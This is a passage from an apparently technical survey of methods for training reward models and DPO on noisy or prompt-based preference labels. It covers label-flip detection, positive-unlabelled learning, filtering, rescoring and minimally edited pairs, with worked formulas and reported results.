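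They tested the method only with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. On a summarization task with 20% flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie. It measures the chosen response's lead over the rejected one under DPO's score, then standardizes it using a running mean and standard deviation. A high standardized lead shifts weight towards the ordinary DPO loss, a low one towards the loss with the preference reversed, and one near zero towards a loss that discourages a lead in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the leads are not very informative at first.

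With 20% of labels flipped at random, a flipped pair received a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped pair about 73% of the time. The method did much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped labels on pairs they call hard. With 5% corrupted, the figure was 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 10% it was 37%. The method usually rated the corrupted labels as more trustworthy than the others. Any existing errors among the other labels are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the lead can be misleading when the trained model and its frozen copy share systematic errors.

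They also trained on HH_Golden without flipping any labels. Its chosen responses are higher-quality replacements for the originals. PLC-DPO's responses beat ordinary DPO's in 74.3% of comparisons, and rDPO's did so in 78.9%. Few of these labels are likely to be wrong, so the improvement probably came from something other than finding errors.

### The limit for a single label

Even with random flips and perfect knowledge of the true scores, one label per pair is rarely enough to show whether that label was flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how often the best possible test would be wrong. Suppose the true scores of the two responses differ by $d$ points and a flip is as likely as not. The test's error probability is

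$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses' scores differ by 2 points, careful judges pick the lower-scoring one 12% of the time. A single such choice looks the same as a flipped label.

For $n$ pairs with the same large difference $d$, the expected number of mistakes is about $n e^{-|d|}$, which is small only if $|d|$ is larger than $\log n$. Luo and colleagues prove that recovering every flip requires differences of this order. If a fixed share of the pairs has differences below some constant, the probability of recovering every flip falls to zero as the data set grows. For 100,000 pairs, $\log n$ is 11.5 points, a difference at which judges disagree about once in 100,000 decisions. A developer therefore cannot expect a complete list of the wrong labels, though a reward model can still be useful without one.

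Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the model is trained on the label as given, at 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 0 the model is trained on the reversed label. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. They prove that, in a simplified linear model, the method finds most detectable flipped labels if the initial fit points in roughly the right direction.

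Systematic errors can violate that condition even when they affect only a minority of labels. Ordinary DPO then starts from the wrong direction, and RW-DPO stays near it. In simulations where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the direction DPO learned was off by an average of 34 degrees. RW-DPO reduced the average error only to 32 degrees, while training on the correct labels reduced it to 9.

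In the language-model test, 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped at random. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. RW-DPO's responses beat those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels in 54.1% of comparisons on average. PLC-DPO's win rate was almost the same, at 54.0%, but by Luo and colleagues' measure, its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would. A high win rate after training on noisy labels is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the errors.

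### What a small set of judged pairs adds

Judging a random sample of pairs provides evidence about quality that does not come from the labels. If a share $e$ of $n$ judged pairs turns out to be mislabeled, ties left out, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

At an error rate of 25%, auditing 500 pairs gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the sample consists of ten groups of 50, such as ten subjects, the margin for each group is 12 points. Reducing it to 4 points in every group would take about 4,500 pairs in total.

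Comparing the groups can reveal systematic error, but small differences may be due to chance. Even if the true rate were 25% in all ten groups, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 16% and the highest about 34%. Rates of 5% for mathematics and 60% for casual conversation would be much too far apart for chance to explain.

The choice of groups also affects whether the errors appear random. In the running example, the pattern appears only when the developer groups the pairs by whether the response that the *judge* preferred has the marker. Comparing pairs whose chosen response has the marker with pairs whose rejected response has it seems more natural, but gives an error rate of 22% in both groups because quality and the marker are independent under each prompt. The table shows the expected result of auditing 500 pairs, each with one good and one poor response.

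| Which response has the marker | Pairs | Wrong labels | Error rate, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the better one | 282 | 2 | 1% ± 1 |
| Both or neither | 130 | 29 | 22% ± 7 |
| Only the worse one | 88 | 80 | 91% ± 6 |

A simpler check compares the labels with the judge on the 370 pairs in which only one response has the marker. The labels favor the marked response in 97% of these pairs, and the judge favors it in 76%. This gap exposes the bias even if the developer doesn't know how the errors arose, though someone must first think to test that feature.

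The judge must also be free of the same bias, because a judge who likes the marker would agree with many of the wrong labels and narrow the gap. Random mistakes by the judge would pull every group's measured error rate towards 50%.

Judged pairs can help with training as well as measurement, but they have to be representative. Qu and colleagues compared their consistency goal with a version that learned its weights from correctly labeled pairs. On summarization with 20% random flips, the version with correct labels won 52.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the version using the consistency goal won 61.6%. With 40% flips, the version with correct labels did slightly better, winning 62.6% compared with 61.1%. They suggest that a small set may not represent the full range of preferences, even if its labels are correct. Random flips also give correct labels less of an advantage than systematic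 errors would.

Correct labels can be more useful for training than for estimating the matrix. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on a million clothing photographs with noisy labels and calculated the matrix from about 50,000 hand-checked ones. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Further training on the hand-checked photographs raised it to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on those photographs alone.

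## Does positive-unlabelled learning fit preference data?

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from a set of good examples and an unlabelled set of good and bad ones. It roughly fits comparisons between human demonstrations and a model's own outputs, because some of those outputs are as good as the demonstrations. It fits prompt-based pairs badly, because the positive prompt also produces some bad responses. A related method handles two mixed sets, but it mainly corrects the size of the scores, and it fails when a stylistic marker distinguishes the sets.

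### Learning without bad examples

Suppose every response is either good or bad. The class prior $\pi$ is the share of good responses among those the classifier will meet. If the classifier gives a response the score $g$, let $\ell(g)$ be the loss when the response is good and $\ell(-g)$ the loss when it is bad. Ordinary training minimises the risk, or average loss:

$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(g)] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-g)]$$

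Without bad examples, a developer can't compute the second term directly. But the unlabelled set contains good and bad responses in the proportions $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, so subtracting the good responses' part leaves the bad responses' part:

$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(g)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell(-g)] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(-g)]$$

For example, suppose the prior is 0.4. Treating every unlabelled response as bad gives an average loss of 0.9, and treating the known good responses as bad gives 1.8. The good responses among the unlabelled ones account for $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$ of the 0.9, which leaves 0.18 for the bad ones.

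A large network can memorise the known good examples and give them enormous scores. The subtracted term then grows and the estimated loss for the bad responses falls below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) therefore replace the last two terms with zero whenever their sum is negative. They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The uncorrected version overfitted badly, while the corrected one ended with the lowest test risk, below that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits.

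Kiryo and colleagues assume that the developer knows the prior, but they also tested values up to 20% too low or too high. Values that were too low did more harm. On one set of photographs, a prior 20% too high even gave the best result, probably because a higher prior triggers the non-negative correction more often, which limits overfitting.

### Which preference data meet the assumption?

The subtraction works only if the known good responses are a random sample of all good ones. Otherwise their average loss is a poor estimate of the average loss on the good responses in the unlabelled set.

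Human demonstrations are close to a random sample of good answers when people write the same kind of answers as the model's good ones, but not when the demonstrations have a style of their own. If people write in plain paragraphs and the model always uses bullet points, the model's good answers don't resemble the demonstrations, and the subtraction removes the wrong amount.

Responses to a positive prompt more directly violate the requirement that the labelled positives be good. In the running example, 30% of them are poor, so using them as known good examples would teach the classifier that some poor responses are good. Outputs from a stronger model or a less noisy policy have the same problem.

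### Two prompts, two mixtures

Let $\theta$ be the share of good responses under the positive prompt and $\theta'$ the share under the negative one. Write $G$ for the distribution of good responses and $B$ for that of bad ones, and suppose for now that both are the same under the two prompts. Then

$$p_+ = \theta G + (1-\theta)B, \qquad p_- = \theta' G + (1-\theta')B$$

This is learning from two unlabelled sets. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, prove that one unlabelled set is not enough to rewrite the risk in general, but two sets with different shares of good examples are. If $\theta > \theta'$, the risk is

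$$R = \mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[a\,\ell(g) + b\,\ell(-g)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_-}\big[c\,\ell(-g) + d\,\ell(g)\big]$$

with the coefficients

$$a = \frac{(1-\theta')\pi}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad b = -\frac{\theta'(1-\pi)}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad c = \frac{\theta(1-\pi)}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad d = -\frac{(1-\theta)\pi}{\theta-\theta'}$$

The running example has $\theta = 0.7$ and $\theta' = 0.4$. With a prior of 0.5, the coefficients are $a = 1$, $b = -0.67$, $c = 1.17$ and $d = -0.5$. The negative coefficients cancel the contamination. For good responses, the loss for predicting "good" gets a total weight of $0.7 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which is the prior, and the loss for predicting "bad" gets $-0.7 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 1.17 = 0$. For bad responses, the two totals are 0 and 0.5, so the sum equals the risk on correctly labelled data. PU learning is the special case in which $\theta =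 1$ and $\theta' = \pi$.

The formula needs three numbers that can't be estimated from the unlabelled sets alone: $\theta$, $\theta'$ and $\pi$. The label error rate doesn't determine them either, because shares of 0.7 and 0.4 give an error rate of about 22%, and so do shares of 0.65 and 0.35. Someone would have to judge a sample of individual responses from each prompt to estimate the shares.

Similar prompts are a problem because the denominators shrink as $\theta$ and $\theta'$ approach each other, which increases the coefficients and the effect of chance. In Lu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the classifier's error rate was 2.3% with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, 3.0% with 0.8 and 0.2, and 4.2% with 0.7 and 0.3.

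### The uncorrected score already ranks correctly

An ordinary reward model trained on prompt-based pairs learns the log density ratio, $\log(p_+/p_-)$, as derived earlier. If $G$ and $B$ really are the same under both prompts, this score already puts the responses in the right order. Let $t = G(y)/B(y)$, which is higher for responses that are more likely to be good. Dividing both mixtures by $B$ gives

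$$\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} = \frac{\theta t + 1 - \theta}{\theta' t + 1 - \theta'}$$

and the derivative with respect to $t$ is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta') - \theta'(1-\theta)}{(\theta' t + 1 - \theta')^2} = \frac{\theta-\theta'}{(\theta' t + 1-\theta')^2}$$

This is positive whenever $\theta > \theta'$. The ratio therefore rises with $t$, and so does the probability $\pi t/(\pi t + 1 - \pi)$ that the response is good. The label error rate affects only how steeply the score rises.

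Correction still matters for calibration, meaning whether a stated probability matches how often a response is good. A classifier that treats the positive prompt's responses as good and the negative prompt's as bad would give a response with a log density ratio of 0.4 a 60% chance of being good. Solving the ratio for $t$ gives 5.8, so with a prior of 0.5 the true probability is 85%. A developer who discards every response with less than an 80% chance of being good therefore needs the corrected probability, though the order is enough for keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses.

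The same proof covers PU learning, which is a special case. With unlimited data, even a classifier trained with every model output labelled as bad would rank the outputs correctly against human demonstrations. The practical gains from PU learning must therefore come from calibration or from better behavior with limited data.

It also helps explain why wrong shares did little harm in Lu and colleagues' tests. On digits with true shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the error rate stayed between 4.19% and 4.25% when they misstated $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by up to 20%. They used the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric. With such a loss and a prior of 0.5, both sets get the same weight, $0.5/(\theta-\theta')$, so misstating the shares only rescales the loss. The prior for the digits was 0.49, so this test could hardly have shown any harm.

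The proof applies to each request separately. If a "helpful" prompt makes the answers to some requests worse, $\theta$ is below $\theta'$ for those requests and the score ranks their responses backwards, even if $\theta$ is above $\theta'$ on average over all requests.

### The marker breaks the assumption

In the running example, the stylistic marker is much more common under the positive prompt, so good responses differ between the two prompts, as do poor ones. The table applies Lu and colleagues' formula anyway, with the true values of $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a prior of 0.5.

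| Response | Density ratio $p_+/p_-$ | Corrected "probability" of being good |
|---|---|---|
| Good, marked | 7.88 | 224% |
| Poor, marked | 2.25 | 124% |
| Good, unmarked | 0.22 | −38% |
| Poor, unmarked | 0.06 | −64% |

The poor marked response still ranks above the good unmarked one. As with rDPO's correction, training with the ordinary logistic loss would keep widening the gap between their scores.

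The impossible percentages can at least serve as a warning. If only the shares of good and bad responses differed, the density ratio would have to lie between $(1-\theta)/(1-\theta') = 0.5$ and $\theta/\theta' = 1.75$. No classifier could then tell which prompt wrote a response with accuracy above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta-\theta'}{2} = 65\%$$

when it sees equal numbers from each. The marker alone allows 85%. A developer who has estimated the two shares by judging single responses could run this check before training a reward model. A high accuracy would show that the prompts changed more than the shares, but not whether the extra difference is harmful. The positive prompt might also have made the good responses better still.

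### Robots learning from demonstrations

PU learning entered reward modelling through robotics, in Xu and Denil's *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). The paper starts from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from a robot's attempts and rewards the robot for attempts that resemble the expert's. GAIL treats every attempt as bad because the robot made it. As the robot improves, many attempts succeed, and the classifier can then tell them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details such as the lighting.

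Xu and Denil instead treated the attempts as unlabelled and added the non-negative correction. They tested the method on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The classifier worked from images and had 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. Every method learned to walk. On lifting, the PU version came close to the expert and beat GAIL. On stacking, GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the PU version did much better but fell short of the best possible result.

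The classifiers' mistakes fit this explanation. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected new ones from the same expert, while the PU classifier accepted both.

In a harder test, the objects surrounding the target had different shapes in the demonstrations and in the robot's own environment. The shapes were a perfect marker of each image's source, which violates the random-sample assumption, but the PU version still beat GAIL. Xu and Denil explain that the PU loss pushes the network to accept some share of the unlabelled attempts, while the network's own tendencies determine which ones. This can prevent the worst overfitting even where the theory gives no guarantee. It might work less well with prompt-based pairs, because some responses to the negative prompt also contain the marker, and the network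 could accept those first.

Xu and Denil chose the prior by trying several values, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. The classifier labelled everything a failure when the prior was low and a success when it was high. No fixed value can be right throughout training, because the share of successful attempts rises as the robot learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets the prior to 0.5 without a search.

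### Clicks and copies

Chatbot users leave another kind of positive-only data. Copying an answer suggests that the user liked it, but users may also like answers they don't copy. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the copied answers aren't a random sample of the liked ones. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they enjoy.

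Their method, ImplicitRM, replaces the class prior with two estimates for each response: the probability $p$ that the user likes it and the probability $t$ that the user would act on liking it. The chance that the user liked an uncopied response is then

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If $p = 0.8$, this probability is 29% for a response that users would copy nine times in ten if they liked it, and 78% for one they would copy one time in ten. Training uses these probabilities as labels and updates both estimates in turn.

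Wang and colleagues tested the method on three existing data sets, using the ratings to label each response as liked or disliked. They hid all the dislikes and some of the likes to simulate copying. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied as bad | 12% | 15% | 55% |
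| PU learning with non-negative correction | 28% | 47% | 65% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Ordinary PU learning achieved most of the improvement on the first two data sets. Estimating $t$ also helped, since freezing that part of ImplicitRM lowered the HelpSteer figure from 31% to 22%.

Real logs would be harder to learn from because they record only how often users copy a response, which is the product $pt$. If 80% of users like a response and half of those copy it, the data look the same as if 50% like it and 80% of those copy it. The loss is also symmetric in the two estimates, so it can't determine which of them measures liking. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased only if the estimated group probabilities are already correct. In their experiments, both estimates used features from an existing reward model, which may have helped the method find the right answer.

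### Writing like a particular user

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one person's past writing as the positive set and other people's writing as the unlabelled set. Its method, C-BPO, trains a language model with DPO's score on single texts instead of pairs. If it treated all the other people's texts as bad, it would also penalise ordinary competence, such as knowing how to write an abstract. C-BPO therefore subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the loss for treating the person's own texts as bad, and applies the non-negative correction.

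The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote. All three methods trained Mistral-7B.

| Task | User's own texts only | Other users' texts as bad | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Forum posts | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| Headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

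On every task, treating other people's texts as bad worked slightly worse than ignoring them. C-BPO did better than both. But C-BPO also changes how training sets the dividing line between good and bad scores, so the subtraction may not explain all of the improvement.

Other people's texts don't contain a hidden sample of this user's writing, so the random-sample assumption is false here. Ma and colleagues reinterpret $\alpha$ as how much the user's preferences overlap with everyone else's. To estimate it, they train a classifier to recognize the user's texts, then divide its average output on other people's texts by its average on unseen texts from the user. Averages of 0.2 and 0.8 would give $\alpha = 0.25$. The best value was higher the more similarly the other users wrote, and the estimate came close to the best value for randomly chosen users.

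A distinctive style lowers this estimate because the classifier then gives other people's texts low scores. That does little harm in personalization, where the model should learn the user's style. In prompt-based data, a marker would lower the estimate in the same way and weaken the correction where the developer most needs it.

### Auditing a model judge

The positive class can also be correct decisions rather than good responses. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for mistakes that language models make when judging pairs of responses. Their positive examples are pairs for which a person has identified the better response, and their unlabelled examples are pairs that only the model has judged. The class prior is the share of the model's decisions that people would agree with.

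Their method, PUAudit, works in four steps:

1. Represent each pair by the direction from the losing response to the winning one, using the internal features of an existing reward model.
2. Discard the human-verified pairs whose directions are least typical.
3. Match a share $m$ of the unlabelled pairs to the verified ones as closely as possible.
4. Reverse the model's decision on pairs with a weak match or none.

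With a small Mistral model as the judge, this raised agreement with people by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the type of question. With a Qwen model, the change ranged from −0.7 to +6.9 points. With GPT-5.4-mini, agreement rose from 78% to 80%.

Zhang and colleagues set $m$ by measuring how often the judge agrees with people on held-out pairs. They found that the wrong value can be harmful on one set of questions, where the judge originally agreed with people 78.1% of the time.

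| Share matched, $m$ | Decisions reversed | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 0.70 | 28.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.90 | 9.7% | 81.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 78.8% |

The best of these values is above the true share. Interpolating between 0.7 and 0.9 suggests that setting $m$ to the judge's actual agreement rate of 0.78 would have left agreement roughly unchanged. About two thirds of the reversals were right at 0.9, compared with fewer than half at 0.7. A developer who is unsure of the prior would therefore do better to reverse too few decisions than too many.

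The same procedure could audit generation-based labels, with the prior equal to one minus the label error rate. But Zhang and colleagues drew their verified pairs at random, and they note that in practice people tend to check fluent or important outputs and leave weaker ones unreviewed. A developer who checks a random sample also finds wrong labels and can train an ordinary classifier on both kinds, so PU learning is most useful when only the correct examples are recorded.

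## Do filtering, rescoring and better-matched pairs reduce the error?

Filtering and rescoring can lower the label error rate, but a lower rate doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Better-matched pairs can help even if the error rate stays the same, because they remove the incidental differences between the responses that turn scattered label errors into a consistent bias.

### Two filters in ALMoST

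Kim and colleagues clean ALMoST's pairs with a heuristic filter, which removes stock phrases and suspiciously short chosen responses, and with a veto by a reward model trained on StackExchange answers. The heuristic filter has an exact rule for length. If $M$ is the mean length of the five responses in characters and $S$ is their standard deviation, a pair survives only if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one or longer than

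$$M - \frac{S}{2}$$

Suppose the five responses, from supposedly best to worst, have 60, 400, 300, 340 and 200 characters. The threshold is then about 200 characters. The filter drops all four pairs in which the 60-character fragment is the preferred response and keeps the other six, including the one in which the 300-character response is preferred to the 340-character one. If the fragment had come from the weakest set-up instead, the filter would have kept all ten pairs.

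The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

| Way of choosing the better response | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ALMoST's reward model, both filters | 65.2% |
| StackExchange reward model alone | 63.7% |
| ALMoST's reward model, no StackExchange veto | 63.3% |
| Always the longer response | 59.4% |
| ALMoST's reward model, no heuristic filter | 55.5% |

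The heuristic filter made a far larger difference than the veto. Without the filter, the reward model did worse than a rule that only counts characters. The veto added about two points, and the final model beat the StackExchange model by even less.

Kim and colleagues designed the length rule to catch failed generations without teaching the reward model that longer is always better, so it keeps some pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. But the rule adds a bias. When one response falls below the threshold, the rule keeps the pair only if the longer response is the chosen one, so an unusually short response never beats a longer one in the remaining data. This is right when the short response is a fragment, but wrong when the best answer is a single word. A limit on the difference in length, in either direction, would not have this effect.

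Kim and colleagues argue against a length bias by noting that their reward model is more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response. This shows that the model learned something besides length, but it could still overvalue length, because favoring longer responses improves accuracy on this test. Its accuracy on the 40.6% of pairs in which people didn't choose the longer response would be more informative.

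### What a veto leaves behind

A reward model always gives the same two texts the same scores, so when it filters out pairs whose labels contradict its scores, every remaining label matches the one those scores would have produced. The generation-based label therefore only affects which pairs stay in the data. That selection can preserve a bias even if the filtering model doesn't have it.

In the running example, the labels prefer a poor response with the stylistic marker to a good one without it 91% of the time, which is odds of about 10 to 1. Suppose a judge picks the good response with probability $a$, whichever response has the marker, and the developer drops every pair on which judge and label disagree. The odds in favor of the poor response become

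$$10.3 \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If the judge is as accurate as the StackExchange model (63.7%), the veto lowers the overall label error rate from 22% to 14%, but the poor marked response still wins 85% of its remaining comparisons. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the error rate falls to 3%, but the poor marked response still wins 53%. The veto reverses that preference only if the judge is right in more than 91% of these pairs.

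Relabeling the same pairs with the 90% judge would leave 10% of the labels wrong instead of 3%, but the reward model would rank the responses correctly because the judge's mistakes aren't correlated with the marker. A developer who uses a good judge only to remove the pairs where it disagrees with the label therefore loses the best evidence against the marker.

### Rescoring with the same model

Yang and colleagues tested relabeling by keeping RLCD's response pairs and having the model that wrote them compare the two responses and supply new labels. They trained LLaMA-7B on each version of the data and had GPT-4 compare the results on 1,000 examples per task. One of the tasks, writing a story outline from a short premise, was new.

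| Task and what GPT-4 judged | Prompt labels preferred, 7-billion model | Prompt labels preferred, 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness task, harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Harmlessness task, helpfulness | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness task | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The small model was much better at writing contrasting responses than at comparing them. Yang and colleagues suspect that asking such a model which response is "less harmful" may bias it towards the worse one simply because the question contains the word "harmful". The larger model's judgments were about as useful as labels inferred from the prompts, and apparently more useful for outlines.

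However, the rescored version's advantage on outlines is based on GPT-4's judgments and might disappear with human raters, who did not evaluate that version. In a separate comparison at the same scale, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines to RLCD's 64% of the time, while human raters slightly preferred RLCD's.

Better judging can also produce a worse assistant. Yang and colleagues gave the 30-billion-parameter judge worked examples of harmlessness judgments, which raised the accuracy of RLAIF's reward model from 45.7% to 57.0%. GPT-4 then found the resulting RLAIF assistant less harmful than RLCD's in 57.9% of comparisons but more helpful in only 43.1%. The RLAIF assistant answered many requests with nearly the same apology, even when a user only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. The examples dealt only with harmlessness, so the judge probably stopped rewarding anything else.

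### Rescoring with probabilities

DLMA, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the prompt-based label and adds $R$, the difference between the two responses' log density ratios, to the training loss. If $g$ is the chosen response's lead under DPO's score, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(g - 0.2R)$$

with $R$ limited to between −40 and 40. When the two responses start level, a pair with $R = 30$ pushes them apart with a strength of 0.998, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. A pair with $R = -20$ pushes with a strength of only 0.018. Training therefore almost ignores a label that the score strongly contradicts, but never reverses it.

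With unlimited data, subtracting $0.2R$ from $g$ in the loss wouldn't change which responses the model prefers. The observed posterior for two texts is $\sigma(R)$, so the loss is smallest when $g - 0.2R = R$, or $g = 1.2R$. Ordinary DPO would learn $g = R$, which gives the same ranking. The score can help only because real data contain few examples of each kind of pair, and it adds information about how typical each example is.

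On safety-related requests, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model to one trained by RLCD in 43% of comparisons and the RLCD model in 25%. Those two models also differ in training algorithm, since RLCD doesn't use DPO. Liu and colleagues' ablations separate the changes:

| Change to DLMA | DLMA preferred | Changed version preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score in the loss | 30% | 17% | 53% |
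| Reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Both responses from the same prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |

The score helped, but the choice of training algorithm and the contrast between the prompts mattered more. DLMA beat DPO trained on the data set's human-judged pairs, by 45% to 34%. Those pairs contained different responses from the ones DLMA trained on, so the result doesn't show that labels based on the score are better than human labels.

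### Have stronger judges changed the answer?

A judge model can label responses less accurately than the probabilities of the model that wrote them, even when the judge is much larger. On pairs written from contrasting prompts, Llama 2 70B matched people's choices 66.2% of the time when asked which response was better, while a score based on the probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote them matched 79.4% of the time. GPT-4 was more accurate than both, so a strong enough judge can produce better labels.

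It is less clear that those labels train better models. In 2025, Geng and colleagues replaced size-based labels with GPT-4o's and found no clear difference.

In *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), too, neither kind of label was consistently better. The paper compared reward models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 requests. In one version, a "teacher" model judged responses from four chat models. In another, based on an earlier method called RMBoost, the teacher was told to edit a response to make it better or worse, and the label came from that instruction. With GPT-4o as the teacher, reward models trained on judged labels scored 70.3% on RewardBench, and those trained on instruction-based labels scored 67.3%. With Qwen3-14B, the order reversed, at 71.8% and 75.2%. The responses differed as well as the labels, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

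Stronger judges have therefore removed the large advantage that prompt-based labels had over labels from a 7-billion-parameter judge. No experiment here shows judge labels having a large advantage on pairs built to contrast, perhaps because the two kinds of label already match on most of those pairs.

### Matching the prompts

RLCD says the two prompts should differ as little as possible in wording. This rule targets the marker rather than the error rate. The helpfulness and harmlessness prompts follow it closely, but the story outline prompts follow it less closely.

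One positive outline prompt ends with "Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns", and its negative counterpart ends with "Here is a very generic outline". Another negative prompt introduces an outline "on a slightly different topic". Both prompts in each pair include the "1." that starts a numbered list, so both responses at least begin in the same format.

The support for strict matching is mostly indirect. Yang and colleagues saw models exploit politeness when the prompts mentioned it, which shows an extra hint can do harm. But Liu and colleagues also tried pairing a positive prompt containing ten numbered safety rules with a short negative prompt that asked for helpful detail. They report that this pair had similar effects to RLCD's closely matched phrases, but give no figures. However, a general win rate might not reveal a new marker, especially if the judge also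 favors it.

If both responses in a pair come from the same prompt, the prompt can't determine which one is labelled as better. Yang and colleagues tested a version of RLAIF in which both responses came from RLCD's positive prompt and the 7-billion-parameter model judged them. GPT-4 preferred ordinary RLCD in 71% to 90% of comparisons, so the wording of the positive prompt wasn't enough by itself to match RLCD's results.

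### Minimal edits

Creating one response by editing the other is a stricter form of matching. Features that both versions share cancel out of the difference between their scores, so only the changed words can influence the reward model.

RM-Distiller builds such pairs from the rejected responses in its judged data. The teacher first writes its own answer to the request and explains why the rejected response is worse. It then edits the rejected response as little as possible to make it as good as its own answer. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list, and the rejected response suggests `L[0]`. The edited version keeps the sentence but replaces `L[0]` with `L[-1]`. The edited version is labelled as better because it was written to be an improvement, but the teacher also scores it, and Zhou and colleagues drop pairs where the improvement is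 too small.

The table shows the results of adding RM-Distiller's components one at a time, with GPT-4o as the teacher. Style favors the better response in RM-Bench's Easy part and the worse one in its Hard part.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs, ordinary loss | 70.3% | 91.9% | 13.6% |
| Score differences must match the teacher's | 72.7% | 90.9% | 19.0% |
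| Edited pairs added | 76.8% | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| Model also trained to imitate the teacher's answers | 79.5% | 86.4% | 32.2% |

Adding edited pairs raised accuracy by 15.6 points where style misleads and lowered it by 11.1 points where style helps, which is the change we would expect if the reward model relied less on style. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the Hard score rose by only 5 points, from 25.3% to 30.3%. Even the best of these models preferred the stylish but worse response in about two thirds of the Hard pairs. Zhou and colleagues added the edited pairs to the original ones instead of replacing them, so the old biases remained in the data, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

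Giving a judge information about how a response was made can also help. When the teacher was given only the two finished texts, it often rated them as equal or nearly equal. Adding the earlier score and the teacher's own explanation of the edit raised the resulting reward model's RewardBench score from 75.8% to 78.7%. However, the teacher is scoring its own edits. If it changes a right answer into a wrong one, the error that caused the change will probably also lead it to score the edit as an improvement.

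### Testing what explains a preference

CAPS (criterion-activated preference synthesis), the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to establish why one response is better before using the pair. It first drops requests where meeting a written criterion doesn't go with higher quality, then examines the individual pairs. Both steps use the same two judges, one that scores responses on the criterion and a "blind" one that scores overall quality without seeing the criterion.

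Let $\Delta_A$ be the chosen response's lead on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ its lead on overall quality. Both must be positive. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and ranks the rest by $\text{AR} \times \Delta_B$. This product equals the smaller of the two leads, so the ranking favors pairs with a clear difference on both scales.

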